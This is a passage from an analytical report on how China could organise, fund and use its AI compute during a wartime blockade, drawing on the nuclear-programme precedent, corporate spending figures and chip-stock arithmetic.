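Training one model across clusters in different cities is much harder. In the usual method, each cluster works on different examples, and the clusters combine their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the changes total 3.2 terabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link would take 64 seconds to send them. If the computing for each step took 20 seconds and could not overlap with the transfer, a step would take 84 seconds, more than four times as long. Ten such links would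 cut the transfer to about six seconds, so engineers could train a model this way across a few well-connected sites. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres.

Clusters can also combine their changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each cluster trains alone for hundreds of steps before merging its results with the others. If the clusters in the example merged every 100 steps, the transfer would add about 3% to the running time. But the copies of the model diverge between merges, which can make training less effective. Most published tests have also used far smaller models.

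Mixing chip types in one pool would also waste computing power. Ascend 950DTs are about half as fast as H100s, so if a pool had equal numbers of each and gave every chip the same work, the H100s would be idle half the time and the pool would lose a third of its combined speed. Engineers could give the slower chips less work, but they would still have to make CUDA and CANN software produce matching results. Giving each type a separate part of post-training would usually be better.

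Within a year, the state could move many scattered Nvidia servers into larger data centers, if it had enough network switches and diesel. Over three years, controlling new chips would probably matter more than pooling old ones. Nearly all new accelerators would come from Huawei and a few other Chinese designers, so officials could choose which firms received them by changing the delivery list.

The government could move people too. Article 49 requires ministries to organize technical and staff support for firms with military tasks. Huawei already has engineers in DeepSeek's offices, and the state could send many more to help laboratories switch to CANN.

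### The case for one national effort

Chinese laboratories have few clusters suitable for the largest training runs, and they divide these among competing models. If five laboratories had equal shares and the state gave everything to one, that laboratory would have five times as much computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, so the transfer would equal about a year of that growth. China could do this only once, and the laboratory would still need good ideas to use the chips well.

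A single effort would also reduce duplicated work. Every laboratory that moves to Ascend chips has to solve mostly the same software problems, and the state could order them to share their solutions. It could also pay for long training runs that companies short of customers could no longer afford. The state could probably recover some capacity from idle public data centres without taking chips from anyone who needs them.

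### The case against

Those idle centres also show how badly officials can allocate computing. Local governments built them in peacetime, when mistakes were easier to correct, and many still had capacity nobody wanted. Officials choosing a national laboratory would face a harder decision with less time, and they might pick a well-connected company over one with better researchers.

DeepSeek's experience with R2 more directly shows the risk of relying on a single national laboratory. Regulators encouraged the company to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the attempt failed. Other Chinese laboratories were free to keep training on Nvidia chips. If DeepSeek had been the only laboratory, the mistake would have held back Chinese frontier AI as a whole.

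Competing laboratories also test different ideas and borrow the ones that work, as Z.ai did with DeepSeek's sparse attention. A merged laboratory could still run varied experiments, but its managers would have to protect projects they thought unlikely to succeed. Researchers who joined a start-up for its freedom or its shares might also work less hard once the state took those away.

Military demands could do the most damage to frontier AI development. Commanders would want computing power to analyse intelligence, guide drones, attack networks and simulate weapons. Much of this work needs smaller models or ordinary simulation and gives useful results immediately, while a frontier project might take a year to produce anything. If the armed forces took a tenth of China's 2.5 million H100e and chose the best clusters, they would use more than half of the roughly 450,000 H100e suited to large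 training runs.

Beijing would probably do better to support two to four laboratories than one, giving each in turn first claim on the largest clusters and requiring all of them to share software for Chinese chips. Each laboratory would have fewer chips than a single champion would, but one failed training run would do less harm. Beijing could set this up quickly because the companies already exist. The main difficulty would be stopping military users from taking the clusters partway through a run.

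### How high frontier AI ranks

No public document ranks frontier AI against missiles, food or fuel as a wartime priority. The best evidence is what the state has prioritized in peacetime. In October 2025 the Party's proposals for the new five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in six fields, including chips, machine tools and basic software. AI models were not among the six. The proposals dealt with AI mainly through "AI Plus", a programme to spread its use through the economy.

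At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi similarly called for China to master advanced chips and basic software, and to orient AI development strongly towards applications. He may still consider frontier research important, since better models also make better applications.

Beijing's decision to keep most H200s off the mainland is stronger evidence because it hurt laboratories that were short of computing power. Beijing evidently valued an independent chip industry more than faster model improvement. A blockade would make Chinese chip factories even more important.

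On present evidence, the state would probably put chip production and AI for current operations ahead of training frontier models. The leading laboratories would probably still keep some large clusters, because the armed forces would want better models for hacking and intelligence work. Frontier training could become a higher priority if leaders came to see the models as weapons. The strongest American models have become much better at hacking, and Chinese commanders would want to match them.

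## The nuclear and satellite programmes as a precedent

If Chinese leaders came to see frontier AI as a weapon, they would probably look to the methods that gave China, then a poor country, an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The Chinese call this effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the two bombs being nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. The programme succeeded even though the Soviet Union withdrew its help partway through. This suggests that China could build advanced chips and AI without imports, though the comparison fits some parts of the AI industry better than others.

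### From Soviet help to the first tests

Mao Zedong authorized the atomic bomb in January 1955, largely because the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told him that China could rely on Soviet protection instead. The Soviet Union nevertheless built China a research reactor and a cyclotron, helped it look for uranium and trained its specialists, according to the Wilson Center. It began helping directly with weapons in 1957, after Mao supported Khrushchev in a Soviet power struggle. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union sent nearly 1,000 experts in all, who helped China set up uranium mines, a fuel-rod factory and a nuclear test site.

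The alliance then broke down. In June 1959 Moscow postponed delivery of a sample bomb and its technical documents. In July 1960 it recalled its experts, and all the military experts had left by the end of August.

China's progress after this loss gives a rough idea of how fast a programme can recover. Within 90 days, on 5 November 1960, China launched its first short-range missile, a copy of a Soviet one, according to The Paper's *冷战时代的中国如何造出“两弹一星”* (2015). After one year, during a famine, its leaders were arguing about whether to continue. The defence industry departments wanted to postpone nuclear weapons and work on conventional ones, but Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran weapons research, wanted to keep going, and Mao and the premier, Zhou Enlai, backed him. After three years, the first atomic test was still 14 months away.

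China exploded that bomb on 16 October 1964. Its physicists then worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb without foreign help, partly during a stay in Shanghai known as the "100 days", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They tested a full hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, two years and eight months after the atomic one. *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025) compares this with seven years and four months for the United States, and credits China's system of national mobilization. Chinese physicists had the advantage of knowing that such a bomb could work, but so did the British, who took four years and seven months, and the French, who took eight and a half years. The Chinese therefore probably deserve some of the credit Jiang gives them.

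The satellite had a slower start. Mao announced in 1958 that China would make one, but little happened until the space physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Zhou at the end of 1964, arguing that the work would also help with long-range missiles. China launched the satellite on 24 April 1970.

### How the programme was run

In late 1962 the Party set up a Central Special Commission of 15 senior officials, headed by Zhou. Unlike the ministry in charge of nuclear work, the commission could give orders to other ministries. In January 1963 the nuclear ministry reported problems with its uranium mines, and by March the commission had settled the most urgent problems. Jiang counts 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, research institutes and universities that worked on the atomic bomb.

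The bomb programme also had priority for people and materials. Official guidelines from July 1958, quoted in TDHJ's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, stated that any other reconstruction projects "will have to take second place".

The commission and the ministry were just as strict about priorities within the programme. A bomb can use either enriched uranium or plutonium, and China began building production lines for both. After the Soviet experts left, officials stopped construction of the plutonium line and concentrated on the uranium plant at Lanzhou, though plutonium research continued. They also suspended the nuclear submarine project until 1965. Theorists were studying the hydrogen bomb before the atomic bomb was finished. China explored several technical routes on paper but built only the most urgent of the expensive factories. Letting a few AI laboratories take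 turns on the largest clusters would follow the same principle.

Many of the leading scientists had trained abroad. In 1999 the Chinese government honoured 23 scientists for their part in the programme, of whom 19 had studied at foreign universities, ten of them in the United States. Jiang points out that most of the staff were young people who had not trained abroad.

Political control also harmed the programme. During the Cultural Revolution, Zhou drew up a list of people to protect, including the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, but it did not cover everyone. In 1968 Red Guards beat the missile-materials expert Yao Tongbin to death, and Zhao Jiuzhang killed himself two years before his satellite flew.

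### What it cost

Nobody outside China had reliable figures for the bomb's cost at the time. *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966), an essay by an American army engineer, estimated the cost from 1957 to the first test at $2.5 billion, excluding missiles. Barnett listed the plants and laboratories that a bomb requires and priced them from similar American ones. His total is about 0.7% of China's estimated output over those years.

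Barnett also collected other people's estimates, which ranged from about $250 million to $6.8 billion. The highest figure is his interpretation of an ambiguous remark by the scholar Morton Halperin that the programme cost about 2% of China's national product.

Barnett's own figure is doubtful. He added the cost of a second enrichment method because he assumed that the Lanzhou plant could not have enriched enough uranium by itself, but it had produced enough by January 1964. The pricing method is also weak. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* warns that what American technicians would spend to reproduce a foreign plant may have little to do with what it cost the foreigners in labour and materials. Jiang claims that China spent far less than the United States or the Soviet Union, but gives no Chinese total.

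Barnett calculated that China could have met the lowest estimate of its total fertilizer needs by importing 38 fertilizer plants for $2.4 billion. China spent a similar sum on the bomb during and just after a famine.

Manpower is no easier to estimate. A Taiwanese estimate from the time gave 1,800 scientists and engineers but left out the far larger number of miners, builders and factory workers. Jiang's count of organizations does not show how many people in each worked on the bomb.

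### How Chinese leaders use the precedent

In 2016 Xi Jinping told leading scientists that China's greatest advantage was its ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things", and called this a "magic weapon". Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, traces the idea back to the bomb programme. Cheung thinks Xi returned the management of Chinese science almost to its Cold War origins by creating a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. But the new commission oversees a much larger system, with many private companies and foreign ties.

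Xi has since applied the idea to AI. In January 2026 he urged ministers to take a "whole-of-nation" approach to technological bottlenecks, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. In February he told researchers and business leaders at a technology park near Beijing to make full use of the country's ability to concentrate resources, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

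Jiang, a former Party official at a uranium plant, proposes reviving the Central Special Commission to direct advanced weapons work. Jiao and Sun present the bomb programme as a lesson for today's contested technologies, in which they include AI.

In public, however, Xi has called for open-source AI development and sharing, most notably when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He has not publicly described AI as a secret weapons project. But he was speaking to foreign guests at the conference, so the speech is weak evidence about what he would do in a war.

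The political version of the story also plays down Soviet help. Jiao and Sun claim that China received no core technology from abroad, yet they also quote Nie's memoirs, in which he says that the Soviet Union provided many key technologies for making nuclear weapons. Nie was in charge, so his account deserves more weight. According to Publishers Weekly, the standard Western history, *China Builds the Bomb* by John Lewis and Xue Litai, finds that Soviet help was critical at the beginning but that the Chinese did most of the work themselves.

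### What takes the place of Soviet help

China has received much more foreign technology for AI than it did for the bomb. It has ASML's lithography machines, Nvidia's chips, published research, free software, and engineers who trained at foreign companies. Its companies have been making 7-nanometre chips for several years, whereas in 1960 China had never made a bomb.

But the Soviet experts came to teach the Chinese how to build and run a nuclear industry, whereas ASML sells finished machines and keeps the knowledge of how to make them. China could also supply its uranium plants from its own mines, while its most advanced chip factories still depend on Japanese photoresist.

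The Soviet withdrawal was also less severe than a blockade would be. Barnett noted that China had economic relations with over 100 countries in the mid-1960s, including every large industrial power except the United States. Western governments restricted sales of strategic goods, but no navy stopped ordinary cargo. A wartime AI programme would have to replace its foreign suppliers while the rest of the economy lost its imports too.

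### A fixed target and a moving one

The bomb's designers had a fixed goal. Once China had exploded a bomb, it had a deterrent, even though American weapons were much more advanced. An AI model becomes outdated much sooner, because rivals keep releasing better ones.

In one way a model is even easier to produce than a bomb, because a single successful training run is enough and the finished model can then be copied at almost no cost. The state could therefore gather chips and engineers for one run, much as it once gathered resources for one nuclear test.

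SMIC has to print millions of dies a year for Huawei's accelerators and increase the share that work. The old programme offers little evidence that Chinese state planning can do this. Cheung finds that Mao-era weapons scientists did original research, but that their innovation does not seem to have reached the production process, and China made few strategic weapons.

### Why other state projects fell short

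China's record with integrated circuits is the most relevant warning. Military demand helped at first. *“Two Bombs and One Satellite” and Chinese computer* (Xu and Si, 2025) describes how Chinese engineers developed computers alongside the weapons programme. China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, only about seven years after the Americans, but it struggled with mass production. In 1977 the physicist Wang Shouwu reportedly told Deng Xiaoping that the country's 600 or so semiconductor factories together made fewer circuits in a year than one large Japanese factory made in a month.

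Jet engines caused similar trouble. China took about two decades to bring its first modern fighter engine, the WS-10, into regular service, and bought Russian engines in the meantime. Its C919 airliner still uses engines from an American-French company. According to Cheung, a 2019 study by the Chinese Academy of Engineering put aircraft engines and integrated circuits among the five industries where China was furthest behind. According to a later assessment, all five were likely to still be behind in 2030.

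| Project | Foreign contribution | Number needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Soviet plants, training and designs | A few at first | Tested in 1964 |
| Satellite | Soviet missile technology | One | In orbit in 1970 |
| BeiDou navigation | The American GPS as a model | Dozens of satellites | Global service in 2020 |
| Space station | Russian equipment and training in the 1990s | One | Complete in 2022 |
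| Y-10 airliner | American engines | Dozens for an airline | Flew in 1980, never entered service |
| Jet engines | Soviet licences, later Russian engines | Thousands | Decades late |
| Mao-era integrated circuits | Foreign research and some training | Millions | Early prototype, tiny output |

BeiDou and the space station are the best evidence that the old methods can still work. Jiao and Sun link BeiDou to three clashes with the United States in the 1990s, including the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, which exposed how weak China's satellite navigation was. American rules kept US satellite parts out of China while engineers built BeiDou, and a 2011 law barred NASA from most cooperation with the Chinese space programme.

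Most of the successes needed only small numbers of a product, which engineers could test one by one at almost any cost, and the state was the main customer. The Y-10 airliner shows that small numbers are not enough without a willing customer. Shanghai's engineers built an aircraft that flew, but the state airline did not want it, and funding ran out in the mid-1980s. Chinese AI accelerators would not lack buyers, since Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

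The engine and circuit makers struggled to make the same difficult part repeatedly, a skill that money and authority could not quickly provide. China has much more of that skill today, as well as recent experience of replacing imports. In 2018 a state newspaper listed 35 important technologies that foreigners controlled, and by 2023 Chinese media claimed that only 14 were left. But RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) says that private companies have driven most of the growth in Chinese AI, and judges that the chip bottlenecks would be hard to overcome even with massive state support.

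The precedent therefore makes a concentrated wartime training run more believable than a rapid increase in chip output. Chinese EUV machines would fall between the two. A few dozen might be enough, but unlike the first atomic bomb, which had to work only once, each machine would have to print wafers accurately every day for years.

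## Paying for AI when exports collapse

The Chinese state paid for the atomic bomb, but private companies pay for most Chinese AI, using profits, investment and bank loans. A blockade would reduce all three. The state could replace much of the lost money because most AI costs are in yuan, which it can create. It could not create the dollars used to pay for imports, but a blockade would also leave far fewer imports to buy.

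### Who pays now

Tencent's capital spending, which covers long-lasting purchases such as servers and buildings, reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. That was more than it spent in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* reports that Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan that quarter and 67.8 billion in the one before (饶, 2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives second-quarter figures for Tencent and the search company Baidu.

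ByteDance does not publish accounts. It first planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of it on AI processors, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. By May it had raised the plan by at least a quarter, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026). It later considered spending as much as $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan at 6.7 yuan to the dollar), according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* (2026).

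| Company | Second quarter, billion yuan | Third quarter, billion yuan | Estimate for 2026, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 67.8 | 50.5 | 237 |
| Tencent | 52.8 | 81.4 | 268 |
| Baidu | 11.4 | Not included | 46 |
| ByteDance | Not published | Not published | 200–470 |
| Total | | | 750–1,020 |

The estimates assume that spending continued at the same rate all year. They are probably somewhat high, since Alibaba spent only 126 billion yuan in the year to March, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. They also include some spending unrelated to AI. But they leave out Huawei, the state telecoms companies and the smaller laboratories, so 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) is a reasonable round figure for all Chinese AI investment in 2026. Four American companies alone planned to spend up to $725 billion.

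Alibaba and Tencent are already spending more than they take in. In the third quarter, after paying for operations and investment, Alibaba was short by 34.5 billion yuan and Tencent by 69 billion. Alibaba does not expect to have cash left over until the second half of 2028. It sold $10 billion of new shares in August to pay for computing, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan coordinated by Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, but war would cut off both this kind of loan and share sales like Alibaba's.

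The smaller laboratories depend on investors. DeepSeek raised over $7 billion in June 2026 in its first outside funding round, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the main backers, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). A later round raised nearly $16 billion, some of it from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Moonshot received about $800 million from Alibaba in an earlier round.

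Z.ai and MiniMax sell shares in Hong Kong. In September Z.ai began raising $5 billion through shares and convertible bonds, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). By late November both companies' shares had fallen to about a tenth of their peaks, so the companies might have trouble raising money even without a war.

The state mostly supports AI indirectly. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan to invest over many years. Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan in financing over five years. Some local governments subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. BOFIT found that investment in chips, circuit boards and information services rose sharply in the first seven months of 2026, while China's total investment fell.

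### How much output a war would cost

China's exports equal about 20% of GDP and support around 13% of jobs, according to the economy chapter of *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Greitens and colleagues, 2025). Losing them would directly reduce GDP by less than 20%, because part of their value comes from imported parts. If 80% of the value were Chinese and a blockade stopped 80% of exports, the direct loss would be about 13% of GDP. Suppliers and shops would then lose business too.

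Published estimates of the economic damage to China assume different kinds of war. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war with the United States over Taiwan would cut China's GDP by 11% in the first year. In its model, neither country strikes the other's homeland. All trade between the two stops, but American allies keep trading with China under 50% tariffs. Fighting disrupts ports across East Asia, Chinese manufacturers lose 30% of their chips, and financial markets suffer a shock like that of early 2022.

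A full blockade would do more damage, because it would also stop most trade with American allies and neutral countries. USIP's *Costly Conflict* cites an earlier Bloomberg estimate of a 16.7% loss. Dabbar's estimate for the loss of seaborne fuel is 17%, but the two cannot simply be added, because a factory without fuel would have no use for imported parts. A fall of about 15% in the first year is a plausible guess for a full blockade, although none of these studies models one.

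### The dollars that could be frozen

China's central bank held $3.1 trillion to $3.3 trillion in foreign currency reserves in 2023 and 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Most of these are bonds and deposits recorded at foreign institutions, which would refuse to transfer them if their governments ordered a freeze. The United States and its allies froze $300 billion to $350 billion of Russian reserves in 2022.

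The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, written with the research firm Rhodium Group in 2023, reports that China held at least $1.1 trillion of American government bonds through American institutions. Sanctions on China's four largest banks would freeze most of their foreign assets, worth about $586 billion, and disrupt roughly $3 trillion of trade and investment payments. The $3 trillion estimate is rough because it assumes that the four banks' share of payments matches their share of foreign assets.

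*Shadow Reserves* (Vassallo, 2024) describes how Chinese state banks and investment funds have acquired dollars that once would have gone to the central bank. Vassallo argues that Washington would hesitate to freeze these dollars because doing so would hurt Wall Street and other foreign financial firms. That is a good argument about a limited crisis, but in a war in which the US Navy was already stopping China's trade, Washington would probably accept much more financial damage.

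China could seize foreign property in return. Atlantic Council (2022) counted $1.9 trillion of foreign direct investment in China, such as factories, and more than $1.2 trillion of Chinese shares and bonds held by foreigners. Seizing factories might help keep them running, but it would not give China dollars to spend abroad.

### Why yuan matter more than dollars

The government can raise yuan by selling bonds to state banks, and the central bank can lend those banks money it creates. The government can then pay Huawei for chips or lend to an AI laboratory. The laboratory pays its engineers and power company, and most of the money returns to Chinese banks as deposits. None of these steps requires a foreign lender. The Atlantic Council's 2023 report notes that Chinese banks borrow mainly from Chinese savers and do not depend heavily on foreign loans.

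China uses foreign currency to pay for imports such as Nvidia chips, Japanese photoresist and computing rented abroad. In 2022 it settled 77% of its foreign trade in currencies other than the yuan. The Atlantic Council expects that China would not run out of foreign currency under financial sanctions, because exporters would switch to unsanctioned banks and keep earning dollars. A blockade would stop most of those exports, but also most of the imports that the dollars buy.

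China would still need some money that foreigners accept to buy goods smuggled in or brought overland, but it would have more trouble finding willing sellers than paying them. The payments would be small compared with its reserves. Gold made up 5% of its official reserves at the end of 2022, or about $165 billion, which is eight times China's chip-materials market in 2024. Foreign governments couldn't freeze any gold stored in China, and Russia already accepts yuan for much of its trade.

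### A laboratory's budget

Building and equipping DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would cost far more than electricity or salaries. By the earlier estimates, construction and equipment would cost more than $10 billion, or more than $2.5 billion a year if spread over four years, and electricity would cost about $220 million a year. If DeepSeek employed 500 people at an average cost of $300,000 a year, salaries would add $150 million a year.

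Chips and the equipment around them make up most of the cost of building an AI data centre. A gigawatt of capacity costs about 160 billion yuan, according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*. The same article reports that the social media company RedNote has budgeted 15 billion yuan for a 600-megawatt site, excluding semiconductors. That is 25 billion yuan a gigawatt, less than a sixth of the full cost.

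| Cost | Currency | Effect of a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips and servers | Yuan | Money is available, but chips are scarce |
| Buildings and cooling | Yuan | Diesel shortages delay construction |
| Electricity and salaries | Yuan | The laboratory can keep paying |
| Nvidia chips | Mostly dollars | Official sales stop |
| Rented foreign computing | Mostly dollars | Access ends |
| Foreign loans | Mostly dollars | New lending stops and repayments may too |

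Once the chips are installed, a laboratory needs much less money to run them. In this example, $2 billion would cover DeepSeek's electricity and salaries for over five years, though repairs would cost extra. ByteDance would lose more because it spends billions of dollars leasing data centres abroad and would lose access to them. It could not spend the money saved on leases on replacement chips in China.

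### What the state would have to take over

Annual AI investment of 1 trillion yuan is small for an economy of China's size. The comparison below uses 2025 GDP and the official 2026 budgets. Government spending means the general public budget, which includes local government spending but excludes some separate funds.

| Compared with | Total, trillion yuan | All AI investment | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
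| GDP | 140 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Government spending | 30 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Official defence budget | 1.9 | 53% | 26% |

If private sources supplied the whole trillion yuan and their funding halved, the state would have to provide 500 billion yuan a year, about 1.7% of its budget, to keep investment constant. If the state already supplied a fifth, it would have to add 400 billion, and its share would rise from 20% to 60%.

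The state might need to add much less, because the industry could not spend a trillion yuan on computing during a blockade. If Huawei kept making 1.5 million accelerators a year and each needed 2.2 kilowatts, including cooling, they would fill about 3.3 gigawatts of data centres. These would cost around 530 billion yuan at Ekonomim's price, or about 260 billion if material shortages halved output. Private companies might be able to pay the lower amount even with half their present funding. The state would then do better to spend its money on chip factories and finding substitute materials.

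### What Russia's experience suggests

Russia has kept spending heavily under sanctions since 2022. Its GDP fell by less than 2% that year, although many forecasters had expected a fall of about 10%, and grew by about 4% in each of the next two years. Military spending roughly doubled as a share of GDP, to about 7% in 2024. The government kept paying soldiers and arms factories in roubles even after sanctions froze about half of its reserves.

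The spending pushed up inflation, which was still above 9% in 2024. The central bank raised its main interest rate to 21%, which made borrowing very expensive for civilian companies. Money also could not replace missing parts. Russian car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022 after foreign manufacturers left and imported components stopped arriving. Chinese AI companies could similarly have plenty of yuan but too few chips.

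Russia is a poor guide to how much income China would lose. Russia kept selling oil and earned more from oil and gas exports in 2022 than in 2021 because prices rose, while China would lose most of its exports. Russia could also buy machinery, electronics and cars from China, but no country outside the blockade could supply China on that scale.

### Where the money could run short

Most laboratories would probably have enough cash for the first 90 days, although foreign loans and share sales would end at once. Glaser and colleagues expect Hong Kong to stop being a global financial centre after sanctions and embargoes, so Z.ai and MiniMax would lose their main way of raising money. Beijing could keep both companies running with loans from state banks.

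Within a year, the large internet companies would have much less to spend. ByteDance earned $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. 凤凰网科技 puts its profit margin at about 16.7%, which implies annual revenue of around $240 billion. It also reports that more than 30% of that revenue comes from abroad. Most of the company's revenue comes from advertising, according to CafeF's *Canh bạc AI trị giá 600 tỷ USD* (2026). If a war ended the foreign business and cut domestic revenue by a fifth, the lost domestic revenue alone would be about $34 billion a year, almost as much as the company now earns in profit.

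The government would lose tax revenue at the same time. China collects roughly 17.5 trillion yuan a year in taxes, so a 15% fall would cost it 2.6 trillion, five times the extra money it might have to spend on AI. Glaser and colleagues report that China's total deficits already approach 9% of GDP. Doubling the official defence budget would cost another 1.9 trillion.

Banks would lose money as exporters went bankrupt. Chinese banks have lent about 270 trillion yuan, and 5% of that is 13.5 trillion, more than thirteen years of AI investment at the 2026 rate. Beijing could order banks to extend bad loans instead of recognising the losses, but supporting failed companies would tie up workers and materials that other industries needed.

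Inflation would limit how much of this the state could cover by creating money. If output fell by 15% while total spending in yuan stayed the same, prices would rise by about 18%. Because domestic demand is weak, Beijing could at first create some money without raising prices much. By the third year, continued military spending and bank rescues could push prices much higher. Cancelling AI investment would do little to prevent this, because it is such a small part of the economy. AI laboratories would therefore be more likely to lose chips and engineers to the armed forces than to lose their funding altogether.

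## How much model training the remaining compute would allow

A laboratory that still had money would be limited by the chips it could get. The country's computing power a year into the war can be estimated with one line of arithmetic:

next year's stock = this year's stock × surviving share + new domestic chips

### How the stock would change

This calculation uses the earlier estimates of about 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 and 2.5 million a year later. It assumes that the war begins at the start of 2027 and that 6% of chips fail for good each year, halfway between the two failure rates used before.

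The forecasts for new Huawei chips were 800,000 H100e in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. Nobody has published a comparable figure for 2029, so the first row of the table repeats 1.4 million. All figures in the table are in millions of H100e.

| Domestic production | New chips in years one, two and three | Stock after one year | Stock after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as forecast | 0.8, 1.4, 1.4 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
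| Halves | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Stops | None | 2.4 | 2.1 |

After 90 days the stock would be between 2.5 and 2.7 million H100e in every case. The middle row best fits the earlier judgement about material shortages. The last row is pessimistic, because factories could probably finish the wafers already on their lines, which would add about 300,000 H100e.

In the first year, the starting stock matters more than factory output. In the middle case, China would have 1.8 million H100e after a year if it has 1.5 million today, and 4.2 million if it has 4 million today. After three years that range narrows to between 3 and 5 million, while the difference between full production and none grows to 3.4 million. The failure rate matters much less, since raising it from 3% to 9% lowers the middle case only from 4 million to 3.6 million. Bringing in the H200s stored in Hong Kong would add about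 half a million.

Production could also exceed the forecast. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a "very aggressive" case in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate at the time, but Epoch AI later estimated the same number. Huawei has since fallen behind that schedule, with about 1.5 million chips in 2026. If it did make 4 million in 2027, each with half the computing power of an H100, China's stock would reach the equivalent of about 4.4 million H100s after one year.

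A forecast by the research firm IDC provides a rough check on the growth rate. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that IDC expected China's AI computing power to grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and 2028. In the table's first case, it grows 2.2-fold over the same period. The slower growth makes sense because IDC presumably did not assume a blockade.

### From chips to training runs

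An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the precision in which laboratories usually report utilization. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that H100e figures normally compare chips by their 8-bit speed. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a laboratory that trains partly in 8-bit, as DeepSeek does, can do more computation with the same chips.

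The next table applies this to some well-known models. The figures for Kimi K2, Qwen3 and V4-Pro cover only pre-training and use the rule of six operations per active parameter for each token. Epoch AI estimated the figures for V3.2, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which is from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Developer | Training compute, FLOP | Days on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
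| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |

Moonshot's and Alibaba's newest models presumably took more compute to train. If their training compute grew as much as DeepSeek's did between V3.2 and V4-Pro, they took about 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, respectively. The largest American training runs of 2026 probably used far more compute than Grok 4's, but companies rarely disclose enough to estimate how much.

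These numbers are small compared with China's stock. The VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, with its 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips, could by itself do about 10²⁶ FLOP a month if it reached the 34% utilization of the Shenzhen project. At that rate, it could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in three days or GPT-5's training in under three weeks. But no Chinese laboratory has described a training run on close to that many Ascends. The largest run described earlier in this report used 8,192.

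American laboratories have far bigger sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The state could also attempt a single national training run. Using a tenth of the country's chips for 90 days at 30% utilization would provide 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Grok 4. After three years of war, the same share of chips could provide 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if chip production had continued, 8.7 × 10²⁶ if it had halved and 4.8 × 10²⁶ if it had stopped. Even the lowest of these figures is about fifty times the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro.

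In a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang argued that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI, because it can connect many weaker chips. Huang has an interest in saying this because he wants to sell chips to China, but his claim is consistent with the arithmetic for a single training run. ChinaTalk replies that a national total hides large differences in chip quality. Much of that computing power is also already in use for other work.

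### What other work would leave

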